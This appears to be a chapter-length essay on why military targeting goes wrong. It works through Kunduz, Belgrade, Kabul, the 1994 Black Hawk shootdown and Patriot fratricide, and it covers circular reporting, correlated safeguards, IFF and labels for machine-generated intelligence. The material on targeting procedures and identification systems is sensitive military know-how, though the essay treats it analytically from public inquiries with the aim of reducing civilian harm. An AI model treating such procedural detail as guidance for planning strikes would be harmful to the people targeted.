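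The colonel never spoke to the informant. A captain in the command centre went back and forth to the interpreter on duty, who had the informant on the telephone. At around 12.30 a.m. the informant reported that armed insurgents were emptying the tankers and that there were no civilians there. The captain had the informant called at least seven times that night to check that this was still true.

The first aircraft ran low on fuel and left. Headquarters would send another only if German or allied troops were in contact with the enemy. At around 1 a.m. the colonel declared "troops in contact", although no troops were in contact in the ordinary sense. Two American F-15s arrived ten minutes later. Their pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people, but the colonel refused and ordered the attack. The F-15s dropped two 500-pound bombs at 1.49 a.m. The dead included Abdul Hanan's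 two sons, who were twelve and eight.

Nobody has established how many people died. Germany's federal prosecutor thought it probable that about 50 people were killed or injured, significantly more of them Taliban than civilians, but the government made payments for 91 dead and 11 injured. The parliamentary group of Germany's Social Democrats (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion), by then in opposition, put the civilian dead at 83 or more, at least 22 of them children. It gave these figures in *Bewertung des Luftangriffs von Kunduz* (2011), its dissenting assessment at the end of a parliamentary inquiry.

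The colonel had reasons to believe the informant, which the prosecutor listed when he closed the criminal investigation in April 2010. The informant had given reliable information a few days earlier, and what he described matched the video. It was the middle of the night, the nearest village was at least 850 metres away and the area was an insurgent stronghold.

But the video matched only the parts of his account that a camera could show. It confirmed that there were tankers on the sandbank with people around them, but it couldn't establish whether all of those people were insurgents, because, as the prosecutor noted, Taliban fighters dressed like everyone else. A crowd that included villagers would have looked much the same from the air. By Goldman's reasoning about agreement, the match was therefore almost no evidence that everyone there was an insurgent, the point that decided whether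 the attack should go ahead.

The informant's record had a similar gap. According to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, the captain suggested searching for the tankers to test his informant's reliability. The informant passed the test when the aircraft found them. That was good evidence that he knew where the tankers were, but much weaker evidence that he knew who was beside them.

It isn't clear that the informant could see them. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion states that he was not at the sandbank and was passing on what "sub-contacts" told him, and that nobody in the command centre knew much about these people. If so, the claim went from an unknown person through the informant, the interpreter and the captain to the colonel. The colonel said he never learned that the informant was somewhere else. He also said he didn't hear that the insurgents planned to strip the tankers and set them on fire, which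 might have mattered because there had been a warning about an attack on the base with vehicles full of explosives.

The claim about the informant's whereabouts is hard to check. In February 2011 a court in Düsseldorf found that Hanan's lawyers had not offered suitable evidence for it. The SPD made its statement six months later, after the inquiry had heard 41 witnesses, but about 80% of the questioning was closed to the public. The governing parties on the committee wrote a different assessment.

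There is less dispute about the seven calls, which all went to the same man. They could have revealed a change at the sandbank, but the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion points out that hearing something seven times from one source does not make it seven times as credible. Four days after the strike, the government told the defence committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, that staff on the spot considered the source very reliable and had sent no other reconnaissance to the river crossing before the attack. On the two-character grade, the informant may have deserved an A or a B, but no independent evidence justified a good number for his claim about civilians.

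A later Bundestag note on a 2016 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice calls the colonel's belief that no civilians were near the tankers a misjudgement. That doesn't make it a crime, and the European Court of Human Rights found Germany's investigation adequate.

Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken, a philosopher of technology, engineer and military reservist, used Kunduz as a case in her doctoral thesis on moral decisions in networked operations. She observed large field exercises, interviewed military personnel and read documents, including WikiLeaks material. *Military networks elicit errors* (2014), a summary of the thesis, describes three pitfalls.

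She calls one of them "predator view", in which people become so absorbed in a screen that they lose sight of what is happening elsewhere and form too simple a picture. A commander is especially at risk when using images intended for pilots, as happened at Kunduz.

Operators can also misread live video. A thermal camera shows a running engine brightly and a child only faintly, which draws the viewer's attention to the vehicle without anyone intending it.

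The last is misunderstanding between allies, whose roles, mandates and procedures may conflict without anyone noticing. The declaration of "troops in contact" looks like an example. The colonel used it to get aircraft, but to a pilot the phrase would normally mean that soldiers on the ground are fighting and need help. The F-15 crews were therefore also relying on a label without being able to see why it had been used.

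Her analysis explains why the video seemed more informative than it was, but it explains less about the informant. A commander who understood infrared images perfectly could still have accepted his word that there were no civilians. Asking the informant "Can you see them yourself?" would have been useful, and the question was simple enough to put through the interpreter.

### Intelligence without a human author

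At Kunduz there was somebody to ask, but by 2025 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was issuing some products that no person had written. Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said at a conference in June that year that the agency now puts a standard frame around every such product with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* quotes him as saying that such a product "has not been touched by human hands". He wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know this so they could judge the risk and ask further questions.

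Whitworth described a matrix that distinguishes between machine dissemination, in which software sends the product out, and machine exploitation, in which software also interprets the image. If only dissemination is automatic, an analyst may have studied the image and can answer questions about it, but if exploitation is automatic too, perhaps nobody has looked at it. An NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense that software also fills in the label, and that the agency could not publish the template or the full text.

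Outsiders know that the label exists and roughly what it covers, but not how often the products are wrong. Whitworth did not mention an error rate or say whether the frame shows the age of the image. He did say that in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, a human may need to double-check the result. The operator needs to know whether somebody has already done so or whether the label means that the operator should do it now.

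Much of NGA's automation still supports human analysts. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, Whitworth explained that software searches satellite images for objects that take up a tiny fraction of the picture, while experienced analysts label examples to teach the models what to look for. Analysts' doubts can also be lost in this labeling. If an analyst thinks an object is probably a launcher but might be a crane, and the form accepts only "launcher", the model is trained as if the analyst had been certain.

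Rules for machine-written products are still developing. According to Pangea Research, a 2024 ODNI standard covers how analysts should document their use of AI tools, but it applies to public and commercial information. In 2025, ExecutiveGov's *NGA Developing AI Standards to Manage Growing Space Data* reported that NGA was working on AI standards to cope with growing amounts of satellite data.

### Labels that stay with the entry

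One repair is to attach the source, date and doubts to the entry itself, so that they remain when the surrounding text is lost. A provenance label for the compound could give the night the informant saw the crates, state that their contents were hearsay, and include the F3 grade and a link to the handler's report. It could also show whether a person or a program chose the category. An expiry label would set a date after which nobody may use the entry until someone has looked at the site again.

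ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) already lists metadata tagging among its methods, along with separate versions of a text for readers with different clearances. ODNI's sourcing rules also let a product keep an identification code after all other source details are removed, because the code is not secret. An operator who lacks the clearance to open the report can give the code to someone who has that clearance. The code would also show when two entries come from the same report.

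The staleness calculation can be used to set the expiry date. If a share r of sites changes use each year, a share p of the entries will be wrong after ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − r) years. At the assumed 2% a year, a commander who will accept 5% wrong entries needs a new check after about two and a half years. For a type of site that changes at 10% a year, the check is due after about six months. A single expiry period for the whole database would therefore be too long for some entries and needlessly short for others.

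There is little public evidence on how well such labels work in targeting. The closest to a field result is an anonymous claim, without figures, that Palantir's new checks have caught some anomalies. American analysts' experience with confidence levels is a reason for caution. They attached these levels to judgements for years, but the National Intelligence University found that repeated revisions of the guidance had not shown that the levels accurately conveyed uncertainty to readers. If most provenance labels have the same default value, operators will learn to ignore them.

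The labels would also take a lot of work. With 1,000 entries and a check every two and a half years, analysts would have to re-examine 400 sites a year to find about 20 that had changed. Under pressure, they might renew an entry without looking properly, and the new date would make an old error more convincing. The software could block any extension of the expiry date unless the analyst attached a newer observation, but a new photograph of a shed's roof still wouldn't show what is inside.

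Provenance can also endanger sources, because the exact night and place may identify an informant. Agencies could tell most readers only the month and whether the source personally saw what was reported, and keep the rest behind the code.

The rule for expired entries also has to depend on which list they are on. An expired target entry should block an attack until somebody has checked the site. But a hospital on the no-strike list must stay protected when its entry expires, or a paperwork backlog could make it a permissible target.

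## When several confirmations share one error

An operator who doubts an entry will usually look for another source that agrees with it. Goldman points out that a copied opinion adds no evidence, and this matters more as the number of reports grows.

Suppose the staff think there is a 20% chance that the compound near the port holds missile parts, or odds of 1 to 4. They then receive three reports that it does, each four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, the staff multiply the odds by four three times, which gives 64 to 4, or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If all three copy one report, the staff should multiply only once, which gives 1 to 1, or 50%. With two independent reports and one copy, the probability is 80%, but the staff see three confirmations on the screen in all of these cases.

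Reports are independent here if an error in one doesn't make the same error more likely in the others. Agreement alone can't show whether they are independent, because true reports agree anyway. Two analysts who have never met can both mistake an inflatable launcher for a real one if they study a picture of it. A satellite and a drone that photograph the same inflatable launcher also add little independent confirmation, even if they belong to different countries.

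### Circular reporting

Copying is especially hard to notice in circular reporting, when a report returns to the place it came from. Suppose the agency that runs the informant shares his report with an ally. The ally's analysts write that the compound "reportedly" stores missile parts and leave out the source to protect him. Months later, an analyst at the first agency finds the ally's paper and records it as foreign confirmation. The informant's story is now counted twice, even though everyone followed the rules.

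Sensor networks have the same problem, which Linköping University's *Sensor Fusion* (2010), a set of lecture slides, calls an information loop. If stations exchange observations without tagging them, a station can receive its own reading back and use it again. The stated uncertainty then becomes too small.

Suppose a radar locates a lorry with a typical error of 10 metres, or a variance of 100 square metres. Combining its reading with one from an equally good, independent radar halves the variance to 50, so the typical error falls to about 7 metres. If software applies the same formula to the first reading and a copy of it, it also reports an error of 7 metres, although the copy adds no information. If it then combines each result with a copy of itself, it reports 2.5 metres after four rounds, even though the typical error is still 10 metres.

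Engineers can correct for shared errors if they know how strongly the errors are correlated, but often they don't. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives three typical cases: joining tracks from separate systems, exchanging data in decentralised networks, and reusing old maps. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, adds that the assumption that errors are independent is routinely wrong for groups of robots that share an environment.

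Covariance intersection, a method that Julier and Uhlmann proposed, is a common answer. It combines two estimates, x₁ and x₂, like this:

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P(ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂)

P₁ and P₂ are covariance matrices, which describe how uncertain each estimate is in every direction. Their inverses measure how much information each estimate contains. The usual formula for independent estimates adds the two amounts in full. Covariance intersection weights the amounts by ω and 1 − ω, which add up to one, so shared information can't count twice. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that engineers choose ω to minimize the resulting uncertainty.

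Covariance intersection is named for the overlap between two ellipses, drawn around the same point, that show the uncertainty of two estimates. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains that, for any known correlation between the estimates, the ellipse of the best combined estimate lies inside this overlap. Covariance intersection produces an ellipse that contains the whole overlap, so its result is never overconfident as long as neither input was.

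For the radar reading and its copy, covariance intersection reports an error of 10 metres, which is correct. It helps more when the estimates complement each other. Suppose one radar is accurate to 10 metres east to west but only 100 metres north to south, and another has the opposite strengths. With equal weights, the method gives an error of about 14 metres in both directions. If the engineers knew that the errors were independent, they could claim an error of just under 10 metres.

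*Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, by Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, proves that the method gives the best possible guarantee for two estimates, but not necessarily for three or more. The method also cannot show whether the radars are following the right lorry.

Staff can apply the idea to written reports. If they cannot trace the three reports on the compound, they can give each a third of its normal weight, so that together they count as one and the probability is 50%. This is too cautious if the reports are independent, but it gives someone a reason to check, because proof of independence would raise the probability to 94%.

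### Three checks with a common weakness

The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Suppose a target folder contains an error and goes through three checks, each of which misses 10% of errors. If the checks are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model for checks that are not fully independent. It divides each check's misses into two parts. A share β has a common cause that defeats all the checks at once, and the rest occur separately. If Q is the chance that one check misses an error, the chance that all three miss it is approximately:

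βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³

With Q at 10% and β at one fifth, the common part is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. The separate part is 0.08³, or about 0.05%. Together they come to about 2%, which is 20 times the figure for independent checks. The fifth is only an assumption, but the result for other values follows the same pattern:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Three checks all miss | Four checks all miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
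| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 20% | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| 50% | 5.01% | 5.00% |

Adding a fourth check makes a set of safeguards ten times better if the checks are independent, but does almost nothing if they all rely on the same information. A headquarters with three checks of the second kind would reduce errors more by basing one of them on different information than by adding a fourth.

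### Belgrade, May 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target, about 300 metres away, was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav army. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained to Congress that July how the checks had failed (Tenet, 1999, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*).

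The CIA had the directorate's street address but needed coordinates. An intelligence officer looked at three maps, none of which showed the directorate or the embassy's current site. He then estimated the directorate's position with methods that soldiers learn for locating distant points on land, and mistakenly picked the embassy. According to the Los Angeles Times (2000), he worked from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets. These methods give only an approximate position and are unsuitable for aiming bombs.

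Reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those in a database. But an analyst at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency had entered the database coordinates after working them out for the building the CIA officer had picked, so the two sets would have matched wherever the officer had marked the map. Tenet called this process circular.

The search for protected sites near the target was a better check because it did not depend on the officer's map. Staff searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and similar places. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy gave the address it had left in 1996, some four miles from the target. Tenet explained that the agencies build these databases to catalogue targets, so embassies get little attention. Because the errors had this common cause, checking another database of the same kind would not have helped.

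American officials had visited the embassy at its new site, and a 1997 intelligence report mentioned its address in passing, but nobody had entered the address in the databases. Nobody asked the people who knew where the embassy was, because the question had not come up. Hess (2000), in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures*, reports that Tenet had warned about the state of the databases in a secret document two months before the bombing.

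Three meetings at the CIA reviewed the nomination without discussing how the officer had found the building. The approving officers outside the CIA then assumed that the location was right. Hamre (1999), then deputy defence secretary, told Congress in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* that these officers did not normally question locations at that stage. He believed, in hindsight, that senior officers would have questioned the location if the folder had named the method. Because the folder left the method out, its readers could not question it.

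Hamre also stressed that he knew of no other such case among more than 900 targets. That is reassuring only about the ordinary process, which this target did not go through. The CIA had assembled the whole package, and the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that this was the only target the agency selected in the campaign, so its record was one error in one attempt. Hamre's review was also unfinished, and he still could not say whether human error or mechanical failure had caused 14 of 30 incidents of unintended damage.

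An intelligence officer with no part in the targeting nearly caught the mistake. He heard of the nomination by chance and remembered that the directorate was a block away. On 4 May he called the task force in Naples. That evening he found information that supported his memory, but he left for a training course without passing it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's list. By the time he reached a different officer in Naples, the aircraft was already on its way. The staff in Europe say they understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target.

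He did not suspect an embassy either. But his memory came from neither the map nor the databases, so it was the only independent evidence anyone offered. China at first rejected the explanation, arguing that American weapons were too advanced for such an accident. Tenet said his investigation had found no one who knowingly targeted the embassy. The House intelligence committee interviewed the officers at both ends of the telephone calls, and its chairman blamed the confusion on simple miscommunication.

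### Kabul, August 2021

The information about the embassy was years out of date. In Kabul, American forces watched their target live for about eight hours and still misunderstood it.

On 26 August 2021 a bomber killed 13 American service members and at least 170 other people at Kabul airport, during the evacuation from Afghanistan. General Kenneth McKenzie, the regional commander, described the next three days in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before his forces carried out a drone strike on 29 August, they received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks. A white Toyota Corolla was among the most frequent details. At 8.52 a.m. on the day of the strike, a white Corolla arrived at a compound that analysts associated with ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State group. Drones followed the car until 4.53 p.m., when one fired a missile at it in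 a courtyard three kilometres from the airport.

The missile killed three men and seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Central Command, Air & Space Forces Magazine and Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* between them describe how the strike cell, the team directing the attack, interpreted what it saw:

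| What the cameras showed | Interpretation at the time | Later explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The driver's party collects a computer bag | The airport bomber had used one | Reportedly his boss's laptop bag |
| Men load containers into the car | Explosives | Water for his home |
| A man walks up to the parked car | A co-conspirator | His cousin, a former US military contractor |
| A large fireball follows the missile | Explosives in the car | Most likely a propane tank |

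Each observation seemed to confirm the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cell judged each of the three sights before the strike to be three times as likely with a bomber as with an ordinary driver. Together they would multiply the odds that the driver was a bomber by 27. But aid workers also collect bags, load cars and meet relatives. If they do so as often as bombers do, the right multiplier is one, and eight hours of watching leave the odds unchanged. The make of car was no better as evidence, because Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan, according to Just Security.

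Some of the interpretations also depended on the suspicion they appeared to support. Military documents quoted in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike* show that analysts judged a package to be explosives from its size and "careful handling". People handle many things carefully, so the handling suggests a bomb mainly to someone who already thinks the man is a bomber. Treating each such interpretation as confirmation counts the original assumption again.

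The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) attributes the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and finds no violation of law. The inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part directly. He told reporters that the intelligence had probably been sound and that the mistake was linking it to that particular house and car.

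It isn't clear whether the first compound belonged to ISIS-K. McKenzie maintained that it definitely did, because someone fired rockets from it the next day. Just Security cites later New York Times reporting that the military still did not know where the right building was. The inspector general's full report is classified. The New York Times obtained 66 redacted pages of a separate military investigation in January 2023 after a lawsuit, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

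Even if McKenzie was right about the compound, the 60 reports were weaker confirmation than their number suggests. They supported the claim that an attack was coming, and some supported the claim that it would involve a white Corolla, but that did not establish that it was this one. As many as six drones watched the compound that morning, which helped if a camera failed, but the cell interpreted all their footage using a single theory.

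### Backups that disappear

Redundancy is easy to lose because a missing backup goes unnoticed until the main system fails. A headquarters that dismisses a reviewer, as the Pentagon did when it cut its civilian-harm teams, may see no difference for months.

When a review team loses a reviewer, the effect on how many errors it misses depends on which sources that reviewer used. Suppose two reviewers search the same database and miss the same 10% of errors, while a colleague who telephones people familiar with the place independently misses 10%. Together, the three miss 1% of errors. If one of the database reviewers leaves, the team still misses 1%, but if the colleague leaves, it misses 10%. That colleague is probably also the slowest of the three, and so an obvious candidate for cuts.

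People also need a second channel for raising doubts. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in Kabul, the supporting teams could add context only through a secure chat. Just Security cites press reports that CIA analysts elsewhere had seen signs of children, but that their warning did not reach the operators in time. In the Belgrade case, the officer had to reach the right person by telephone. The chat and the telephone both worked technically, but neither was a dependable way to stop an attack.

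Human skill can also be a backup if people keep practicing it. An analyst who sees only the images that software has flagged gets no practice at finding what the software misses. The analyst is still officially checking the machine, but may no longer be able to do the job without it.

Philosophers have a related debate about moral skill. "Deskilling" originally described how managers and machines removed craft knowledge from work, which Harry Braverman analysed in 1974. Shannon Vallor extended the idea to soldiers in 2015, arguing that courage and discipline develop only through practice in real war, where mistakes have lasting moral consequences. If machines take over the fighting, their supervisors may never acquire the practical wisdom that would entitle them to overrule the machines.

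Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, replies that this makes military virtue too separate from the ordinary kind. Most modern soldiers see too little combat for it to shape their character, and if only combat could teach people to judge war, civilians would struggle to oversee an army. He discusses Vallor's example of Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who landed between American troops and fleeing villagers during the My Lai massacre of 1968. Thompson's family had valued integrity and condemned racial discrimination, and he had been a Boy Scout and active in his church. Hovd thinks that someone with this background could also supervise autonomous weapons well.

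Hovd sees a greater danger in technology that changes what institutions can do. He argues that professional virtue depends partly on the roles and structures around a person. The Belgrade case fits this well. Some people in the CIA and the Pentagon knew where the embassy was, but no procedure brought them into the discussion.

Neither argument covers how quickly analysts lose their skill at reading imagery, and Hovd accepts that people may need new practical skills to understand an unfamiliar situation. Even if Vallor is wrong about courage, the analyst could still be out of practice. Manual methods aren't automatically safe either, since the officer who misplaced the directorate was using one. A unit that relies on people as its backup could occasionally have them do the task without the software and compare the results.

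### Second looks and assigned dissenters

A second look is most useful when the reviewer starts from the raw material and doesn't know the first answer. In Belgrade, a reviewer could have worked out the directorate's coordinates independently from its street address. Checking whether the existing coordinates matched the database was a much less demanding test. In Kabul, another team could have watched the video without hearing about the suspected bomb and described what the men were doing. That team would lack context and might overlook a real attacker, so its description would have to supplement the first interpretation.

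Some evidence suggests that a second review of footage can find what the first missed. After reports of civilian casualties, the strike cell reviewed its footage again and found partly hidden figures moving in the courtyard. Said's review found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, describes a May 2017 strike during the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, in which a vehicle was attacked because of its speed. Officials who reviewed the footage afterwards quickly identified the two dead as children.

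These reviewers had time, though, and most of them knew that something had gone wrong. Said insisted that the child was not at all obvious to someone watching live. The cases show that the information was there to find, but not how many errors a reviewer would catch before a strike or how many sound attacks the reviewer would wrongly stop.

A red team is a group assigned to argue against a plan or look for its weaknesses. Just Security reports that Said proposed red-teaming, and asks why the military had not adopted such a basic practice long before. The published summary of his investigation is vaguer. It recommends procedures against confirmation bias for urgent strikes and urban terrain but gives no evidence of which ones work.

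Someone assigned to dissent will object whether the target is right or wrong, so by Bayes's rule the objection itself is no evidence either way. Only its content can help. "He might be innocent" adds nothing, but somebody could have answered "Whose office did he stop at?" from a list of aid organisations. By contrast, nobody had asked the officer who telephoned Naples to object, so the fact that he did was already a reason to look again.

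Reviews become a formality when the reviewers receive only the finished folder, or when their objections never change anything. The three CIA meetings on the directorate were nominally reviews, but the participants could not test the method because nobody described it to them. A headquarters could check whether its own reviews work better by planting known errors in practice folders. If two reviewers each miss 10% of 1,000 planted errors, they should both miss about 10 of the same errors if their misses are independent, but about 26 if a fifth of their misses share a cause.

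Reviewers also need the power to delay an attack. Tenet said the doubts about the directorate never reached the senior managers who might have been able to intervene. A commander could require a strike to wait until a named officer has answered any open question about what the building is. For an office block in Belgrade, a day's delay would have done little harm. In Kabul, the cell believed the car could reach the airport within moments, and if it had carried a bomb, the same rule might have given it time to get there.

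## When systems and allies cannot exchange what they know

The officer who doubted the Belgrade target had to find the right person by telephone. Information can also fail to pass between machines, which is harder to notice because a blank screen may mean either that there is nothing to report or that the data never arrived.

Suppose an allied drone crew sees children going into the compound near the port, and its headquarters wants to tell the American staff who are planning the attack. The exchange can fail at four levels:

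| Level | What goes wrong | What the American planner sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical link | An enemy jams the satellite channel | No message |
| Data format | The American software cannot read the ally's coordinates | No message, or a line in an error log that somebody else looks after |
| Meaning of a label | The ally marks the site "inactive" because no soldiers use it; the Americans use the word for a military site that is temporarily empty | A message that seems to agree with the target folder |
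| Permission or procedure | The ally's rules forbid releasing the video, or nobody has the job of sending it | No message |

A jammed channel, a ban on releasing the video, and a day when the drone crew saw nobody all look the same to the planner. The misread label may be the most dangerous of these failures, because the planner has received a message and has no reason to ask for another. The failures also need different repairs. Jamming may need a better radio, a ban on sharing may need an agreement between governments, and misread data may need a change to the software.

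How much an operator learns from an empty screen depends on whether the link works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance a friendly aircraft is in the area and that a working link displays 99% of friendly aircraft. If the screen shows none and the operator knows the link is up, the chance falls to about 0.25%. If the link is down, the chance is still 20%. An operator who knows only that the link is down 10% of the time should estimate the chance at about 2.7%, more than ten times the figure for a link known to work.

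Engineers can remove much of this doubt by making each system send a short signal every few seconds, even when it has nothing to report. If the signals stop, the screen can show a warning. This reveals a broken link, but not whether an ally is withholding information.

### How IFF and shared tracks work

In an IFF system, an interrogator on a fighter, ship or missile battery sends a query, and the other aircraft's transponder replies. A valid reply appears on the interrogator's display.

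In *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, describes the four kinds of question, or modes, that American fighters could use in 1994. Mode I was a general signal with 32 possible codes. Mode II had 4,096 codes and identified the individual aircraft. Mode III was an unencrypted signal for military and civilian aircraft. Mode IV was encrypted and produced a friendly answer only if both aircraft had compatible codes loaded. US forces have since introduced another encrypted mode, Mode 5.

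A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy would find it hard to produce one. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that the aircraft is hostile. The transponder may be broken or switched off, the crew may have loaded the wrong code, the aircraft's own body may block the antenna during a turn, or the interrogator may be faulty. A civilian airliner can't answer an encrypted military question. IFF can therefore identify friends but not enemies. *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, from DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, describes IFF as one component of identification, which forces combine with other techniques.

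Another example is the shared radar picture. Software joins a radar's echoes into a track, a numbered symbol with a position, course and speed. Ships and aircraft exchange their tracks over data links such as Link 16, a radio network with fixed message formats. Friendly aircraft can also report their own positions over Link 16, so a ship can display an aircraft that its radar can't see.

The receiving software has to determine whether another ship's track and one of its own represent the same object, a step called correlation. Small delays make this difficult. A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 kilometres in ten seconds, so a ten-second-old report may appear to describe a different aircraft. If the matching criteria are too strict, one jet appears as two symbols, perhaps one friendly and one unknown. Loose criteria may merge a jet with a missile flying near it and give one of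 them the other's identity, and the operator sees neat symbols after either error.

### Northern Iraq, April 1994

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. On 14 April 1994, two US Army Black Hawk helicopters flew into this zone carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. Two US Air Force F-15s shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft used to direct other aircraft, was watching from over Turkey.

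The AWACS crew knew that the Black Hawks had left the town of Zakhu and were heading east into the zone, but the F-15 pilots didn't. The daily flying orders gave no times for the helicopters, only the words "as required", because their schedules were uncertain. The pilots also had some reason to expect no friendly aircraft, since nobody was supposed to enter the zone until fighters had searched it. They twice reported unknown contacts to the AWACS crew, who never mentioned the helicopters. The Black Hawk crews could have identified themselves, but they were on a different radio frequency and heard none of this.

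IFF should have identified the Black Hawks as friendly. Their pilots were using the Mode I code for flights outside the zone. Other Black Hawk pilots routinely did the same, because nobody had told them it was wrong. The president of the accident board concluded that this was why the F-15s received no Mode I reply. GAO agreed with a later Air Force analysis that he was mistaken. With the settings the lead F-15 pilot described, some of his attempts should have displayed any Mode I or II reply, whatever its code, and the helicopters' Mode II codes were correct.

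On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot said he had at first received a positive reply on Mode IV, the encrypted mode. Nine days later he testified that the reply had lasted only a second, and he attributed it to an equipment anomaly. Neither the board nor GAO could determine why the F-15s received no Mode IV reply after that.

Meanwhile, the AWACS was receiving the helicopters' replies, which began about seven minutes before the shootdown, became more frequent, and then continued without interruption for two minutes. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart. So the pilots were already talking to controllers whose aircraft had received the answer to their question. A radio link, a working IFF system and a common language were not enough, because nobody on the AWACS matched the pilots' contacts to the helicopters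 and told them.

Each pilot then flew past the helicopters once to identify them by eye. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds and took them for Soviet-designed Iraqi Hinds. His wingman looked for two or three seconds from further away. When the lead asked him to confirm, the wingman didn't say that he hadn't been able to identify them.

The pilots were under orders to report unidentified aircraft to an officer on the AWACS who had the authority to stop the attack, but they didn't contact him. He knew about the interception, but he told the accident board that he had no idea they would act so quickly. GAO thought it difficult to predict whether a call would have changed the outcome. A call would at least have brought in someone whose job was to slow things down, and the helicopters posed no threat to anyone.

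### Patriot batteries in 2003

The F-15 pilots could fly closer and look, but the crew of a Patriot battery, which fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles, normally has to rely on its screens alone.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of these missiles did any damage. But Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. They hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk on 2 April (The Register, 2004). According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot also wrongly tracked another US fighter, whose pilot then bombed the Patriot's radar.

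Both aircrews were flying home from missions, which other parts of the allied force could be expected to know. The Patriot crews instead had their system's classification of one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British defence ministry linked the loss of the Tornado to a failure of the aircraft's IFF. The Register also quotes a British minister's report that the American crew was inexperienced and lacked "crucial equipment" that could have helped them identify the Tornado.

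The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that Mode IV had worked very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed permanently.

The panel also found that air defence systems did not routinely share what they saw, contrary to a common assumption. The links, the correlation of tracks and the overall design were "simply not there", so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Its closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak. An AWACS or a ship could have information about a returning aircraft that did not reach the battery.

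Isolation was especially dangerous because nearly everything in the sky was friendly. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of major combat. If 1% of those flights had failed to answer a Patriot's IFF signal once, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights and nine hostile missiles, so about 98% of the silent objects would have been friendly. A crew therefore can't treat silence as proof that an object is hostile, even if IFF works 99% of the time. Real crews also know an object's speed, height and course, though, which separate most aircraft from ballistic missiles.

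Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks, in which people may die if a human decides too slowly. It ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic. The briefing also called for better ways for air defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft.

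The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put Patriot's friendly-fire rate at 18% of engagements, which is consistent with two friendly aircraft and nine missiles, and called that rate unacceptable. The Defense Science Board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Both assessments can be right, because a system can stop nearly every missile and still be bad at recognising aircraft.

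The board cautioned that it often had too little data to establish the exact cause of each incident, and its full report is classified. Its findings therefore describe weaknesses that made such accidents more likely, without proving which one was decisive. The repairs took a long time. According to DOT&E, the Army began operational tests of a Patriot upgrade in September 2016. The upgrade's aims included better identification, Mode 5 improvements and fewer false tracks.

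### The Red Sea, December 2024

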